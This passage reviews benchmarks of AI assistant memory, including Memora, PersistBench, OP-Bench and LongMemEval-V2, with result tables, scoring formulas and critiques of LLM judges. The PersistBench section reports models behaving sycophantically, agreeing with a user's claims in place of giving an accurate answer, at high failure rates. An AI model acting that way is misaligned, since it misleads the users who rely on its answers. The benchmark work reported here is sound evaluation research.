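The benchmark has three tasks. Remembering means reproducing current information, such as the latest version of a project proposal. Reasoning means combining entries, for example to work out how much of a food budget is left. Recommending means suggesting something that fits the user's current tastes, such as a film for someone who is now bored of Christopher Nolan's films.

The score rewards current facts and penalises outdated ones. Each question has $N_p$ points that the reply should contain and $N_f$ outdated points that it should leave out. If $P$ is the share of current points included and $A$ the share of outdated points avoided, the score is

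$$\max\left(0,\;P-\frac{N_f}{N_p+N_f}(1-A)\right).$$

Suppose a user asking about films has three current tastes and two abandoned ones. A reply that reflects all five has $P=1$ and $A=0$, and scores $1-0.4=0.6$. The penalty is fairly mild, since the user would probably notice the Nolan film at once.

These are four of the results, on a scale of 0 to 100, with the weekly score before the quarterly one:

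| System | Remembering | Recommending | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reading the chats | 25.3, then 23.4 | 54.8, then 53.4 | 4.7, then 1.0 |
| A-Mem | 71.8, then 40.8 | 35.0, then 35.0 | 2.0, then 5.0 |
| LangMem | 71.2, then 39.1 | 48.9, then 33.9 | 30.0, then 11.0 |
| MemoBase | 43.6, then 15.2 | 68.9, then 45.6 | 18.0, then 1.0 |

The memory systems used GPT-4o-mini as their reader, so a much weaker model with stored notes beat GPT-5.2 at remembering. GPT-5.2 received only as much of the history as fit in its context window, which limits it most in the quarterly version. Its low score for a single week is harder to explain, given how well strong models read long chats elsewhere. An evidence-only run might have explained it, but the main results don't include one.

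Memory systems lost more points for outdated facts as the history grew. Out of 300 points across the three tasks, their average penalty rose from 18.2 for the week to 29.5 for the quarter. For models reading the chats, it fell from 32.6 to 17.8 because older facts, both right and wrong, had dropped out of the window. The penalty can also change a ranking. In the monthly version, MemoryOS led Nemori by 112.8 to 105.4 before the penalty, but Nemori led by 90.0 to 84.4 after it.

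Uddin and colleagues also read 75 wrong answers by the best memory systems. Outdated preferences caused 16 of the 25 recommendation errors. In one, a user had switched from reading non-fiction to contemporary fiction, and the system suggested a historical biography. All 25 reasoning errors happened because the systems retrieved only some of the entries they needed.

Genies' *When Memory Spans Months*, a post from the company where Uddin worked as an intern, adds results for four newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Fable 5. On the quarterly version they scored between 13.0 and 25.2 at remembering, no better than the older models. They scored zero at reasoning in 22 of 24 runs, and the exceptions were two Fable 5 runs that scored 10 and 5. The post used the data of only one of the ten people. If the questions are spread evenly, that person has five reasoning questions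 for the month and ten for the quarter, so each of those two scores amounts to half a point.

Deletions make up about a fifth of the changes in Memora, so it partly tests forgetting on request. The score depends only on what the reply contains, so a system that keeps a deleted fact but never uses it gets full marks. A user who asks an assistant to forget an illness may well want the record deleted too. To check that it was deleted, a researcher would have to inspect the stored notes.

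### Memory that users don't want

A fact can also be current and still unwelcome in a response. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a personalisation benchmark, gives the example of a hotel recommendation that mentions the user's past interest in facial cosmetic surgery.

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, tested 18 models on 500 items. Each model received between 4 and 16 statements about a user along with a request. In 200 items, the statements concern an unrelated part of the user's life and should not affect the reply. Another 200 contain beliefs or claims about the user, and the question calls for an objective answer. The test here is for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user instead of giving an accurate reply. The other 100 require the model to use a memory, so a model can't do well by ignoring everything. The failure rates, in per cent, include these:

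| Model | Unrelated memory affects the reply | Sycophancy | Helpful memory not fully used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0 | 59.0 | 23.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0 | 87.5 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o | 13.0 | 88.0 | 53.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5 | 100.0 | 4.0 |
| Median of all 18 | 53.0 | 97.8 | 16.5 |

These rates are much higher than an ordinary user would see, because the researchers used a search procedure that favoured items on which models failed. For the first two columns, they also counted an item as a failure if any of three replies failed. If each reply fails independently with probability $p$, the item fails with probability $1-(1-p)^3$, so a 22% chance of failure per reply is enough to produce a 53% rate. The comparison between models is more informative. GPT-4o had a low rate of intrusion, but it also tended to ignore helpful memories.

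Pulipaka and colleagues tested giving the model only memories that resemble the request. When they raised the required similarity from 0% to 60%, intrusions fell from 50% to zero, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%. The same filter would leave out the memory of the user's broken ankle when they ask for weekend ideas.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,700 items built on LoCoMo's conversations to measure three kinds of overuse: irrelevant personal references, sycophancy, and repeating the same few facts in reply to different questions. GPT-4o-mini scored 83.1 out of 100 with no memory, 56.0 with plain search and 41.9 with a memory system called MEMOS. Part of the drop is unavoidable, since a model with no memory can't bring up irrelevant facts. But MEMOS also answered 77.9% of LoCoMo's factual questions correctly, against 48.7% for plain search, so a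 ranking by recall would put it first and hide its tendency to overuse what it recalls.

Asking for evidence of memory can conflict with penalising its overuse. If the assistant congratulated the user on the new workflow and added that it must be a relief after the boss's outburst, it would pass LoCoMo-Plus. Some users would appreciate the remark and others would find it intrusive. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of when a stored preference should guide an answer, describes one way to separate such cases. A related test, HUSH-Bench, compares replies with and without access to sensitive history, and includes requests in which the user explicitly invites the assistant to use that history.

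### From a user to a workplace

In LongMemEval-V2, the history is a record of work. Wu and colleagues collected 1,540 records of AI agents carrying out tasks on a shopping site, its administration pages, a forum and ServiceNow, a system that companies use to manage internal requests. Each record contains the agent's actions and a screenshot of every page it reached. About half the attempts failed, and many questions can be answered only from a failure. The 451 questions cover five abilities:

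- Static state recall: what a page contains and what its controls do.
- Dynamic state tracking: how a page changes after an action.
- Workflow knowledge: the steps of a common task on this particular site.
- Environment gotchas: recurring problems on the site and how to avoid them.
- Premise awareness: noticing that an assumption that is true elsewhere is false here.

The smaller version has 100 records (about 25 million tokens) and the larger about 500 (115 million). Without any records, the best of the strong models tested answered 14.1% of the questions that have no false premise. This figure is low partly because of how the questions were selected. Models often knew the public versions of the software, so the annotators rewrote or dropped any question that fewer than two of four strong models got wrong.

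The memory system passes at most 200,000 tokens to a fixed reader, the small open model Qwen3.5-9B. This prevents developers from raising the score by switching to a better reader, as happens with LongMemEval. Simple search scored 42.8% on the smaller version and 38.1% on the larger. The researchers' best system, which stores the records as files and has a coding agent search them, scored 74.9% and 70.1%. It took about two minutes per question, compared with a tenth of a second for simple search.

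Even so, the design doesn't fully separate memory from reasoning. The coding agent runs on GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model than the reader, and can add a note to the evidence, so it may do much of the reasoning intended for the reader. The search methods used the small model throughout.

The records are also hard to interpret, even when the model is given the right ones. GPT-5.4-mini scored 65.3% when it received only the records that held the answer, and 86.3% when it received only the relevant parts with notes. On the gotcha questions it stayed below 50% either way. The benchmark is therefore a demanding test of work experience, but a poor guide to whether an assistant used mostly for chat will remember a user's sister.

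### What these tests cost

A program can check whether a reply contains "Valencia", but not whether a weekend plan suits someone with a broken ankle. LongMemEval-V2 largely avoids this problem by scoring multiple-choice and other structured answers with fixed rules, and it uses an LLM judge only for gotchas and false premises. Memora uses LLM judges throughout. Three models vote on each of the 7,054 criteria for its 600 questions, which comes to more than 21,000 judgements for every system tested.

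The judges agreed with people on 88.3% of the criteria that people checked. A quarterly question has about 16 criteria on average, so if disagreements were independent, the judges and a person would agree on all 16 only about 14% of the time. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel out in the score, however. For LoCoMo-Plus, the judge's agreement with two annotators was 0.80 and 0.82, compared with 0.90 between the annotators.

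A rubric also ties scores to one idea of a good reply. UTILMEM's reference answer comes from a model, so a better plan than the reference can't score above 10, and an equally good plan with different priorities may score less. Two students inspected 50 items during development and passed at least 45, but checking more is slow because each item requires reading several long chats. Users are best placed to judge whether a memory is unwelcome. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) shows users several versions of a reply that use memory in different ways and collects their preferences.

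Most of the material is still simulated. UTILMEM starts from real student chats and Reddit posts, but in most of its domains models rewrite or extend them. Models wrote the cues in LoCoMo-Plus and all of Memora's chats. Uddin and colleagues argue that simulation makes Memora a lower bound on the difficulty of real use, because real people change their minds without announcing it. That is plausible for updates, but Memora is harder than real use in another way, because its simulated users hold 155 sessions a week, or about 22 a day, for three months.
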